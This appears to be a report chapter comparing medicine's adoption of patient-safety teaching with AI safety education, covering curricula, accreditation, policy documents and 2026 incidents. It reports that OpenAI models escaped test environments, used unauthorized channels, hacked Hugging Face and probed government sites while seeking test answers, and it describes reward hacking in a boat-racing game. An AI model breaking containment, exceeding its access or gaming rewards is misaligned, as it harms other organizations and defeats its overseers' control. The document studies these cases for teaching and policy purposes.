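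How much the television program caused is uncertain. Cooper's first study came out four years before it, and Pierce's department had already joined the research. Holzer approached the Harvard chiefs because of the cost of claims, and Cooper's letter about that episode doesn't mention television. But the Foundation and the society's standards were national projects, and premiums had been a problem since the 1970s without leading to either. The program most likely gave people who were already worried an audience and a reason to hurry.

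The specialty also had advantages that medicine as a whole did not. Anesthesiologists were about 5 percent of American physicians, so a few dozen people could lead them. Gaba points out that anesthesia has no therapeutic benefit of its own, which makes the people who choose it unusually wary of risk. Several of the Harvard hospitals shared an insurer that could show the chiefs exactly which injuries were costing them money. Many of the worst accidents were caused by a lack of oxygen, and devices that could detect it were already on the market or soon would be, whereas general physicians have no equivalent alarm for a missed diagnosis.

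Pierce and Gaba had described this history at one of the Institute of Medicine committee's workshops, and Pierce and Cooper officially reviewed the draft report. *Landmark Report Published on Patient Safety* (Gaba and Cooper, 1999) quotes the resulting passage, in which the committee wrote that few professional groups had shown a visible commitment to reducing errors and that anesthesiology was the most often cited exception. The committee credited new technology, guidelines and standards, human factors work such as simulation, the Foundation, and a leader who championed the cause. It left out the malpractice premiums and the television program, which had made anesthesiologists feel they had to act.

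According to Eichhorn, the Foundation's president objected to the report's emphasis on finding and removing "unsafe providers" and preferred safeguards built into the system.

Gaba and Cooper also traced the committee's recommendations for professional societies largely to anesthesiology's experience, including Recommendation 7.2, which asked for a safety curriculum. Anesthesiologists had changed their daily practice first, and their residents had learned safety mostly by working under the new rules.

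## How much safety is taught in machine learning courses now

Anesthesiology residents learned safety by working under its rules every day. Machine learning students have no equivalent, and many computer science students can graduate without taking a machine learning course. In 2024 the Computing Research Association, which represents North American university computing departments, surveyed departments about their courses in AI, machine learning and robotics. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) reports that 60 percent of those that answered did not require any such course for their general computing degree. Only 56 of the 149 departments answered, and the true share is higher if departments that teach more AI were more likely to reply.

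Students who take an AI course may hear about several subjects with similar names. AI ethics, as universities usually teach it, covers bias, fairness and privacy. AI security is about protecting systems and data from attackers, and AI literacy is about using tools such as chatbots competently. AI safety overlaps with all of these but also covers systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Most published figures are about ethics, so they give only indirect evidence of how much safety is taught.

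### Counting courses

For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026), Muzny, Ithier and colleagues searched the websites of 569 American universities that produce 86 percent of the country's computer science graduates. They used search engines and a language model to find the programs, then checked the results by hand because about a third of the initial links were wrong. In April 2026 they counted 89 AI minors and 73 AI majors, up from 62 majors at the end of January.

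Muzny and colleagues could analyze the requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors. Among the majors, 92 percent required a general AI course, 77 percent a machine learning course, and 37.9 percent a course on AI ethics. Among the minors, 24.1 percent required the ethics course. Muzny and colleagues sorted the AI courses into 13 kinds, none of which was safety, so they would have had to count a required safety course as responsible and ethical AI or as miscellaneous. They also did not examine what lecturers taught, so their data would not distinguish a machine learning course with two good lectures on safety from one with none.

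The ethics course was required by 25 majors. Muzny and colleagues could not analyze the requirements of seven others. If all seven also required the course, at most 32 of the 569 universities, or about 6 percent, would have had such a major. AI majors are still small but growing quickly. A Stanford report that Muzny and colleagues cite found that only 104 students graduated with a bachelor's degree in AI in 2023. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the AI major grew from 37 to 328 students in three years, according to The College Fix's *Universities report boom in AI courses, degrees amid surging employer demand*.

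The Los Angeles Times article *USC and UCLA bet big on AI* (August 2026) gave a more favorable picture of ethics teaching, reporting that nearly all the campuses starting AI programs were requiring ethics courses. It covered a handful of new programs, mostly in California, and may have counted general ethics courses, whereas Muzny and colleagues counted only courses about AI. Stanford and Berkeley, which the newspaper said had the state's biggest computer science departments, had no undergraduate AI degree.

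An earlier survey sorted 202 university courses on the ethics of technology into 15 topics, one of which was AI and algorithms. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) used that survey to describe a course at the University of Amsterdam on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency. The course was compulsory for every student in the AI master's program.

Courses on safety itself are mostly electives. Harvard offered a graduate course called AI Safety in the fall of 2025, and Stanford has an introductory one. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a course that combined philosophy, AI safety and the social study of technology. It was open to students of any subject, and its designer expected majors from computer science to psychology. Such a course can reach students who wouldn't take a technical one, but machine learning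 students have to seek it out.

Measuring how much safety ordinary courses teach would require reading their syllabuses and assignments. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) describes work of this kind, though on societal harms in general. Its researchers are coding the materials of 16 courses to see whether lecturers connect each harm with the technical mechanism behind it. A lecture on unfair lending, for example, might not explain how a model learns the unfairness from its data. The work is unfinished, and 16 courses are too few for a national figure.

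### New requirements in 2026

Several American universities introduced compulsory AI courses in 2026, but their stated aim was mostly AI literacy. Indiana Public Media's *IU, Purdue add AI requirements to curriculum ahead of new school year* (2026) reports that every first-year student at Indiana University's business school must take two courses on generative AI. The second covers the risks of AI along with marketing, accounting and building AI agents. Purdue undergraduates must take one course that meets criteria such as using AI ethically and protecting their own critical thinking.

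The University of Dayton requires first-year students to take "AI Fundamentals" and "Human Dignity in the Era of AI", according to K99.1FM's *University of Dayton to require AI courses for first-year students*. The University of Tampa replaced a compulsory coding class with a one-credit course on judging what AI systems produce, according to FOX 13 News' *University of Tampa requiring students to take new generative AI class*. These courses are for all students, including those who will never train a model.

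Purdue's requirement shows how quickly a university can act. The trustees approved it in 2025, and by the following August the faculty had adapted enough courses that 22 qualified and had changed 331 plans of study. Medical schools took far longer to start teaching patient safety, though Purdue's task was easier because its rule let departments adjust existing courses.

This year's incidents, in which AI systems broke into other organizations' computers, have had a clearer effect on security teaching. Geller (2026), in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education*, reported in October that classes and professional certificates in AI security were appearing across the country and that student interest in AI safety was surging. Certificates are usually optional, so the new programs will mainly attract people who already care about the subject. Purdue's and Indiana's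 requirements can't be a response to the summer's incidents, because both universities had begun work on them earlier.

### The computing guidelines

The nearest thing to a national curriculum for computer science is a set of voluntary guidelines. Two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, have issued them about once a decade, and universities around the world use them, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) joined the two societies for the latest edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023).

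ACM (2025) divides computer science into 17 areas and sets a minimum of 270 classroom hours for the core, which ACM (2024) defines as the topics every graduate must know. AI gets 12 of those hours, or 4.4 percent. The previous edition, from 2013, assigned none of its highest-priority hours to AI.

| AI unit | Core hours | Core content closest to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 2 | An overview of AI's economic, societal and ethical impact |
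| Search | 2 | None |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 1 | None |
| Machine learning | 4 | Models' shortcomings; bias and "unintended consequences" |
| Applications and societal impact | 3 | Pitfalls of generative models; human autonomy and oversight |

None of the 12 AI units is devoted to safety. The unit on applications and societal impact comes closest, but its three hours have to cover a practical application, generative models such as chatbots, and an overview of AI's effects on society. The overview has six topics, one of which combines human autonomy and oversight with regulation. If a lecturer gave each part an hour and divided the last hour evenly among the six topics, that topic would get ten minutes.

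The remaining seven AI units are optional. They include one on robotics, whose suggested topics include autonomous weapons and human control, and one on agents, which are programs that act on their own. Some relevant machine learning topics are also optional, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a goal from someone's behavior. Safety researchers have studied it as a way to avoid specifying the goal incorrectly.

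The CS2023 committee recommended teaching ethics, fairness and trust alongside the methods they apply to, and advised against a separate class. This is sensible, because students can see what a safeguard is for when they learn it with the method. But it makes it hard to measure how much is taught, as happened with medical schools that taught errors and apologies inside a general course on doctoring.

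The committee finished its work in January 2024, when, by its own account, generative AI in its current form was about a year old. It warned lecturers that AI would keep changing and that they would need to consider adding newer material. If the societies keep to their usual schedule, the next edition will come out in about 2033. In the meantime, the Computing Research Association's *Designing AI Curriculum Pathways* (2026) offers advice that draws on workshops with 29 participants, each from a different institution, as part of a National Science Foundation project.

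Nobody has to follow this advice. Muzny and colleagues found no documentation of a university applying CS2023 to its whole curriculum. They cite a 2026 study by Xia, Li and Cheng that found course topics matched the guidelines well, but its comparison relied on counting words. They also cite teachers at liberal arts colleges who argued in 2025 that no model curriculum could suit every computer science program.

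### What the accreditor requires

ABET accredits American degree programs in engineering and computing. Its 2026–27 program criteria for computer science include algorithms, programming languages and operating systems, but not machine learning. Data science programs must cover data ethics, including algorithmic fairness. Cybersecurity programs must teach students to apply "adversarial thinking" and "systems thinking". Patient safety teachers also used the term "systems thinking" for the habit they tried to instill, though ABET doesn't define it in these criteria and probably means something broader.

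ABET is now writing its first criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning. In October 2024 it chose CSAB, the member society responsible for its computing criteria, to lead the work. A year later ABET asked for public comment on a draft that required AI programs to cover "Ethics and responsible AI". In July 2026 its computing commission approved a version that changed this to "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" (CSAB, *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes*, 2026). It is one of seven fundamental topics in at least 42 credit hours of coursework.

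Under the timetable in CSAB (2026), the final vote was due on November 6, 2026, and the criteria would take effect in fall 2027. The criteria specify topics but no courses. A department could satisfy the phrase with a thorough course on preventing serious harm, or with a few classes on biased data and stolen passwords.

Even so, the wording of the ABET criteria goes further than the LCME's standards, which still do not name patient safety as a required subject. But the ABET criteria apply only to programs with AI, machine learning or a similar term in their titles, so they would not cover a student who learns machine learning in a computer science degree.

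ABET's computing commission has also approved for comment a change to the general criteria, which every accredited computing program must meet. According to CSAB, the change would add the responsible use of AI to the required computing topics, and ABET will not take final action until the fall of 2027. The proposed text lists responsible use with the "techniques, skills, and tools" of computing practice, so the requirement seems to concern how students use AI tools, and a program could meet it without teaching students how to build a safe system.

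### Who decides

In computing, departments and individual lecturers decide most of what students learn. The table compares the outside bodies with those in American medicine.

| | Medicine | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary model curricula | Association of American Medical Colleges, specialty societies | ACM, IEEE, AAAI |
| Accreditor | LCME for medical schools, Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education for residencies | ABET, if the university applies |
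| Effect of having no accreditation | Graduates lose the ordinary route to residency and a license | Graduates can still work in the field |
| Common examination | United States Medical Licensing Examination | None |

The third row matters most. Nobody needs a license to train a model, so a department that ignored ABET would lose only its accreditation, which many well-known computer science departments have never sought. Computing also has no test like the one Japanese medical students take before they begin clinical work.

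The new curriculum at the University of Illinois Chicago shows how much discretion a department has. UIC Today's *UIC Engineering launches AI curriculum initiatives* describes three levels of AI study for computer science majors from the fall of 2026. At the basic level, students must take technical electives, and the department encourages but doesn't require them to choose AI courses for some of these. A new AI literacy course that includes social and ethical implications is for students outside computer science.

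This independence lets a lecturer who wants to teach safety add a class on it next term without waiting for an accreditor. But she can also drop the class the term after, and her successor may never have heard of it.

### Textbooks and other material

Lecturers often follow a textbook, so popular textbooks have some influence over courses. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has 28 chapters. The 27th is on philosophy, ethics and safety, and AI safety is the last of seven topics in its section on ethics. The first chapter also explains that giving a machine a fixed goal is risky because people rarely manage to state exactly what they want.

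Books about machine learning in particular tend to give the subject less room. Neither Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) nor *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, has a chapter on safety. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) ends with a chapter on ethics that begins with value alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match human ones. The four books discussed in this section are well known but not a systematic sample. Among them, the newer ones cover more. In the two that have a chapter on the subject, it comes at or near the end, where a lecturer short of time is most likely to cut material.

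Teachers who want to cover more safety can find free material. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), a textbook that anyone can read online. Its chapter on safety engineering includes James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which medical students also learn. BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit, runs online courses in AI safety, and the designer of the philosophy course planned to recommend one of them to her students. MATS, a research program based mainly in Berkeley, California, pairs trainees with experienced safety researchers for about three months.

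Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded all three organizations. Its staff have long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, which may influence what these programs emphasize. Companies also fund teaching material. *Cultivating New Guidelines for Inclusive AI Education in Higher Ed* (Halmi, 2026) describes guidelines for teaching responsible AI that the nonprofit AI4ALL is preparing with money from Google's charitable arm. Lecturers would benefit from knowing who paid for the material they use.

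AI4ALL started the project because many faculty members told it they wanted to teach responsible AI but lacked the time and resources to create courses. Directors of medical clerkships reported similar obstacles in 2012, when free materials on patient safety had been available for several years.

### Is there enough settled content?

Russell has long argued that safety should not be a separate specialty. He often points out that civil engineers have no special name for building bridges that stay up. On this view, a machine learning course that leaves out safety teaches the subject badly, because a model that does harm has failed.

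A lecturer could accept that and still object that civil engineers know how to keep a bridge up, while nobody has an agreed method for ensuring that a very capable AI system will do what its makers intend. Researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, which present techniques will still work on stronger systems, and even which problems belong to the field. An introductory course normally teaches material that will still be valid in ten years, such as linear regression, but a lecture on this year's method for restraining chatbots may be out of date before the students graduate.

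This is a good reason to keep a survey of current safety research out of a first course, but not to leave out the ways that systems fail. In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average.

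Students can understand the boat example once they know what a reward is, and they can reproduce something like it in a small exercise. Later discoveries will not make the result false. It shows that a system can do very well on the measure its designers chose and still fail at what they wanted. The four core hours on machine learning in CS2023 already include model evaluation, so a lecturer could use the example there without adding an hour.

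Medical schools and hospitals taught root cause analysis and team training when there was little evidence that either saved lives. But medical teachers did have well-documented failures and a theory of why careful people caused them. Machine learning lecturers also have a growing collection of failures, but they have much less to teach about prevention. Some may prefer not to raise a problem in a first course if they can't tell students how to solve it.

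## Documents and events that might play the report's part for AI

A lecturer may find it harder to avoid problems she can't solve if her students are already reading about them in the news. *To Err Is Human* put many medical teachers in that position. It gave a count of people already harmed, came from an author with standing, received wide coverage, and described remedies that a teacher could turn into a class, such as team training. Medicine also had an accreditor, the LCME, that could have required those classes. In AI, three documents and a series of accidents since 2023 have shared some of these features.

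### Three documents

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and groups that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

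The organizers of the statement wanted people to feel able to talk about extinction risk from AI. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement's preamble said experts could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, the organizers hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions the public treats as respectable. They probably had some success. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at the statement very carefully, and in November 2023 he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

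But a skeptic could not check the statement as McDonald and others checked the Institute's estimate, because the Institute had compared deaths that had already happened with deaths on the roads, while the Center compared extinction from AI, which has never happened, with pandemics and nuclear war. Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) noted that experts had come together "again", two months after Elon Musk and others had called for a pause in AI development, and asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

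The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, published in 2023, gives a lecturer nothing to teach beyond the fact that well-known people were worried. The closest thing to an effect on courses was the free textbook that Dan Hendrycks of the Center published the following year, though he might well have written it without the statement.

The *International AI Safety Report* is much longer and more careful. Bengio chaired the second edition, which came out on February 3, 2026. The governments at Bletchley had asked for the series (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the more than 100 experts who worked on it had full discretion over the content. The Institute of Medicine had a similar mix of official standing and independence.

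The experts reviewed what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging and how well present safeguards work. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that they set out specific scenarios and forecasts, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports their conclusion that existing safety practices cannot keep up with the risks. A lecturer could assign a chapter of their report but would have trouble building a class on prevention from it, because its main finding about prevention is that current measures are insufficient.

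Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. This probably helps keep so many governments on the panel, but it also gives universities no particular action to take. Medical schools were slow to act even though the 1999 committee made nine recommendations. The AI report is also part of a regular series, so few people will be surprised by its next edition. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Bengio's team meant the findings to inform a summit of governments in India later that month. The release names no audience in education.

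The third document is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published on July 28, 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the letter's request that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter's opening, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress.

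Senior signatories of the letter include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The number of signatures had risen from 1,134 to 1,324 by the time the programmer Willison wrote about the letter.

The signatories asked for the means to carry out a slowdown if one became necessary, not for a slowdown itself. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this is because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. A university department loses nothing to its rivals by adding a class on safety, but the letter gives lecturers little to teach in one, because it is a request to the government for tools that mostly do not exist yet.

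### The attack on Hugging Face and the disclosures after it

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

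OpenAI published a fuller account in August. It had reduced the safeguards on several models to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The models, chiefly one that OpenAI used only for internal research, communicated through unauthorized channels, reached the internet and got into other organizations' systems. Doan and Anderson, in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, describe the models' aim as cheating, since they were searching for the test answers.

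Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long. Two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 more pages the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted missing or failing to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company traced the behavior to more than two months before the attack and concluded that the models' alignment with their makers' goals had failed as much as security had.

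These documents are machine learning's closest equivalent to the published case of Joan Morris. Students could list the events in order, mark the points where someone might have stopped them, and ask which earlier decisions made them likely. However, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13. If the behavior formed in May, most of the latent conditions, in Reason's term, fall outside that week, and students would have to rely on the company's own investigation for those.

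*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists further disclosures in September. On September 24 Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for health spending statistics on June 18, almost a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The portal held only aggregate figures, and the agent saw no personal information. The next day OpenAI reported that its agents had used several American government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign of a compromise. Transluce, a research lab, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

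People disagreed about what had gone wrong. Industry critics told the Associated Press that the companies had simply been careless about security. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, objected to the language of AI "going rogue" because it suggests that "it's not us to blame, it's the model". Hospitals once blamed the nurse in much the same way and left the ward unchanged. Klingebiel was speaking in July, before OpenAI accepted in its August report that it had missed warnings.

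In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called the attack a wake-up call but noted two caveats. OpenAI had switched off guardrails it would normally have in place, and the models were trying to pass a test rather than pursue goals of their own.

Specialists were less surprised than the public. Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers who built the test, told Doan and Anderson that his team had expected models to look for shortcuts and had designed a way to detect them. Models had cheated before, but only inside the test environment. The public learned about the cheating when it reached another company, much as people had learned about hospital injuries eight years after the New York study measured them.

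### How the candidates compare

The table sets the candidates beside the 1999 report.

| Candidate | Harm already done | Author | Coverage | Remedies ready to teach | Body able to require the teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human*, 1999 | 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year | Independent committee of the Institute of Medicine | Main television networks; half the public followed it closely | Team training, analysis of errors | The LCME, which did not use its power |
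| Statement on extinction, 2023 | None; a possible future harm | More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers | Wide but brief | None | None; addressed to nobody in particular |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Evidence on emerging risks, with scenarios and forecasts | Over 100 experts, with a panel that governments nominated | Mostly technical, legal and business readers | A survey of safeguards, with the finding that they fall short | None; no recommendations |
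| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None; a warning about automated research | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies | Business and technology press | None; asks for tools to be developed | None; addressed to the US government |
| Attack on Hugging Face and later disclosures, 2026 | Several intrusions; no reported injuries | OpenAI, METR and Redwood, Australia's government | International news, congressional hearings | A detailed case to analyze; better control of tests | None; lawmakers' proposals concern developers |

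No AI candidate has a number like the report's estimate of as many as 98,000 deaths a year from medical errors. The estimate mattered because it led people to see Betsy Lehman's death as an example of a common problem rather than a freak accident. A reader of the Hugging Face reports cannot yet tell whether the attack was a freak accident or an example of a common problem.

The accidents have an advantage over the documents because they are actual events. In some respects the attack fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the 1999 report did, because it was sudden, nobody staged it, and it struck an identifiable company. But the harm was slight. An event in which nobody was hurt can attract attention for the harm it could have done, but that attention may fade more quickly, especially if several similar disclosures follow within ten weeks and the public gets used to them.

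To Err Is Human put the victims, the national death toll and the remedies into a single book. For AI, the comparable elements are also spread across separate documents. Bengio's international report has official standing, OpenAI's report describes accidents, and the employees' letter demands action. The panel behind the international report could combine its official standing with accounts of accidents in the next edition, which would come out in early 2027 if the series keeps its present pace. It would still need to make recommendations, which it has so far avoided.

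The last column is the same for every AI candidate, and a better document or a worse accident would not fill it. ABET's new criteria come closest, but they would cover only AI degrees at universities that want accreditation. The comparison with medicine is less discouraging than it looks, because many medical schools taught safety even though the LCME did not use its power to require it.

### What had followed by December 2026

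*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) describes two bipartisan bills that House members introduced on July 23, within two days of OpenAI's announcement. The AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors cited the attack, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reporting. It built on a draft from June, so the attack may have hastened it but did not prompt it. Similarly, the Healthcare Research and Quality Act of 1999 was already on its way before the Institute's report came out.

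The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the attack that its sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill was still in committee on November 26.

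Researchers and legal experts discussed how to hold AI developers responsible at a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30 (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, promised a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. The proposal put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). President Trump preferred the accord he and six technology executives had signed that month, which relies on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors (WPXI, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*).

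Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that none of the federal proposals had become law by late November. Some states had gone further, but California's law on publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical incidents took effect in January 2026, six months before the attack. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates in the midterm elections. The question combined AI with data centers, which some people oppose for reasons unrelated to rogue agents. The Democrats won both houses, but when the roundup was written it was not yet clear what form their effort on AI would take.

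Congress took until 2005 to protect the safety data that hospitals report, so four months without an AI law is not a sign of failure. But the main proposals of 2026 deal with audits, liability, reporting and shutdown powers. They require nothing of universities, just as the 1999 recommendations required nothing of medical schools.

The companies acted sooner. Ortutay reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models the day after it disclosed the contacts with government websites. On September 28 it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The organization where the failures had happened made these decisions itself. Its equivalent in medicine is the hospital, and the 1999 committee considered safety systems inside hospitals the ultimate target of its work.

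The effect is harder to find in universities. Geller wrote that the incidents had "further underscored" a need for security education that employers and governments already felt. The new courses he described prepare people to protect AI systems that businesses and governments use. That is a valuable subject, but a different one from how a model comes to pursue the wrong goal, and the courses mostly reach students who choose them.

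The schedule for Harvard's graduate course *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) lists a lecture on cyber capabilities on September 10, the second of the fall, and one in October on grading and reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Both topics fit the July attack well. But the attack did not create the course, which had already run in 2025, and the two essays that applicants had to read first date from July 13 and 16, before OpenAI revealed its part. The attack may still have changed what the lecturer said about these topics.

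December is also early to look. Lecturers had probably planned most of their fall courses before July 21, and any resulting changes to introductory courses would not appear until 2027. Medical schools, too, had hardly changed their courses a few months after *To Err Is Human*.

### Research on AI incidents

People who worry about advanced AI often speak of a "warning shot", a failure that does limited harm and alerts everyone to a greater danger. Researchers have studied something similar, usually through public databases of AI incidents, but have looked more at companies, journalists and laws than at teaching.

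*AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (2024) argues that an incident becomes a public issue only through the behavior of many people online who find it troubling. One of its examples is an AI model that offensively labeled a photo of a Black couple. The argument is close to Kingdon's idea of a symbol that catches on, and it explains why the most severe incidents don't always get the most attention. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) looked for factors that make an organization more likely to respond formally to an incident. It drew on 638 reports about 48 incidents, all of which had received an official response from the organization allegedly responsible. These incidents had about 13 reports each, which suggests that they were among the better publicized.

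*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes classifying types of incident by phase, as an epidemiologist might, from those with no known occurrence to those that are spreading rapidly or have become endemic. It recommends that regulators focus on the last two groups and correct for press coverage, which overrepresents cases that are viral but not severe. A curriculum committee could use the same advice, since examples chosen from the headlines would teach students about the most newsworthy failures rather than the most serious ones.

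Incidents have influenced laws. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) gives examples from before the current generation of AI, among them a British algorithm for sorting visa applications, a law on AI in job interviews and a California law that requires automated accounts to disclose that they are automated. Each response covered little more than the problem that prompted it.

The incident databases cannot supply the missing number, because they contain only what someone noticed and reported. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, acknowledged that although a search for "policing" found 14 distinct incidents, nobody could tell from them whether such incidents were becoming more common. The Harvard team in New York could estimate a rate because it drew its records from a complete list of discharges.

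They also differ in what they count, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares their definitions. The AI Incident Database includes any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Another collection counts sudden events that become public. Under the second definition, the June intrusion into the Australian health portal was not an incident until someone announced it in September.

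Forecasts have these problems too. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects three scenarios from data in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, covering 2018 to October 2024. In the worst scenario, there are more than 2,500 incidents a month worldwide by 2030. The total is a poor measure of harm, because one incident may be a death and another an embarrassing translation. The number of reports can also grow because journalists become more interested.

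Other industries avoid part of the difficulty by counting near misses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) reports that American regulators of nuclear power, aviation and laboratory research all have clear rules for reporting events that came nowhere near hurting anyone. Life sciences laboratories must report any escape of an organism from containment, even if it could not have made anybody ill. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to report a model's escape from its test environment, an event that the Kill Switch Act's definition leaves out. The paper proposes tying the reporting duty to the safety claims a developer makes, and it acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that a developer can reduce its reports by claiming less.

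The companies' logs of what their agents did are the best source for a count. OpenAI found the contacts with government websites by reviewing its own agents' behavior. If outside reviewers read a random sample of such logs from several companies and applied one definition, they could estimate how often agents go beyond their instructions and how often this does damage. They would disagree about some cases, as the Harvard reviewers did, but they could calculate a rate because they would know how many logs they had reviewed.

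### Does machine learning need such a moment?

The argument that machine learning courses need such a document or event starts from the crowded timetable. The computing guidelines give machine learning four core hours, and each topic in them has a lecturer who thinks it essential. Medical schools were in the same position, and many found room for safety only after the publicity of 1999. In Japan, the school that taught the most hours on safety was one whose hospital had mixed up two patients. On this view, people who set courses know about many worthy subjects but add one only when they would be embarrassed to leave it out.

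Courses in AI, however, have been changing quickly without a disaster to prompt them. Observer's *As A.I. Majors Grow, Universities Race to Keep Curricula Relevant* (2026) reports that at least 70 American colleges offer AI majors, up from five colleges five years earlier. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania replaced roughly 40 percent of his natural language processing course in one year to keep up with large language models. A lecturer who can change that much of a course can also fit in a class on safety.

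The example is weaker than it looks, because Callison-Burch was also under pressure after the technology made part of his material obsolete. Much of the rest of the pressure comes from employers and students, according to the Los Angeles Times article *As computer science enrollments drop, artificial intelligence classes fill up* (2026), which describes colleges adding AI classes for psychologists and musicians because graduates in every field face questions about their AI skills. But few employers outside the AI companies are likely to ask applicants about alignment. Callison-Burch's course was also specialized. Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon told Observer that his university concentrates on the mathematics that will outlast any particular system. Introductory machine learning courses do the same, so they change least.

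Anesthesiology is the best evidence that a profession can teach safety without a national report, because its residents learned safety from the way their departments worked. In AI, companies could play a similar role. There are few of them, more than a thousand of their employees have already signed one letter on the subject, and new graduates would learn their safety practices on the job. But rising insurance premiums and an alarming television program also pushed anesthesiologists to act. If Hawley's liability bill became law, AI developers might feel a pressure similar to the rising premiums. They would then have a reason to prefer graduates who understood how systems fail, and university departments pay attention to what employers want. Several of these steps are uncertain, starting with whether the bill will pass.

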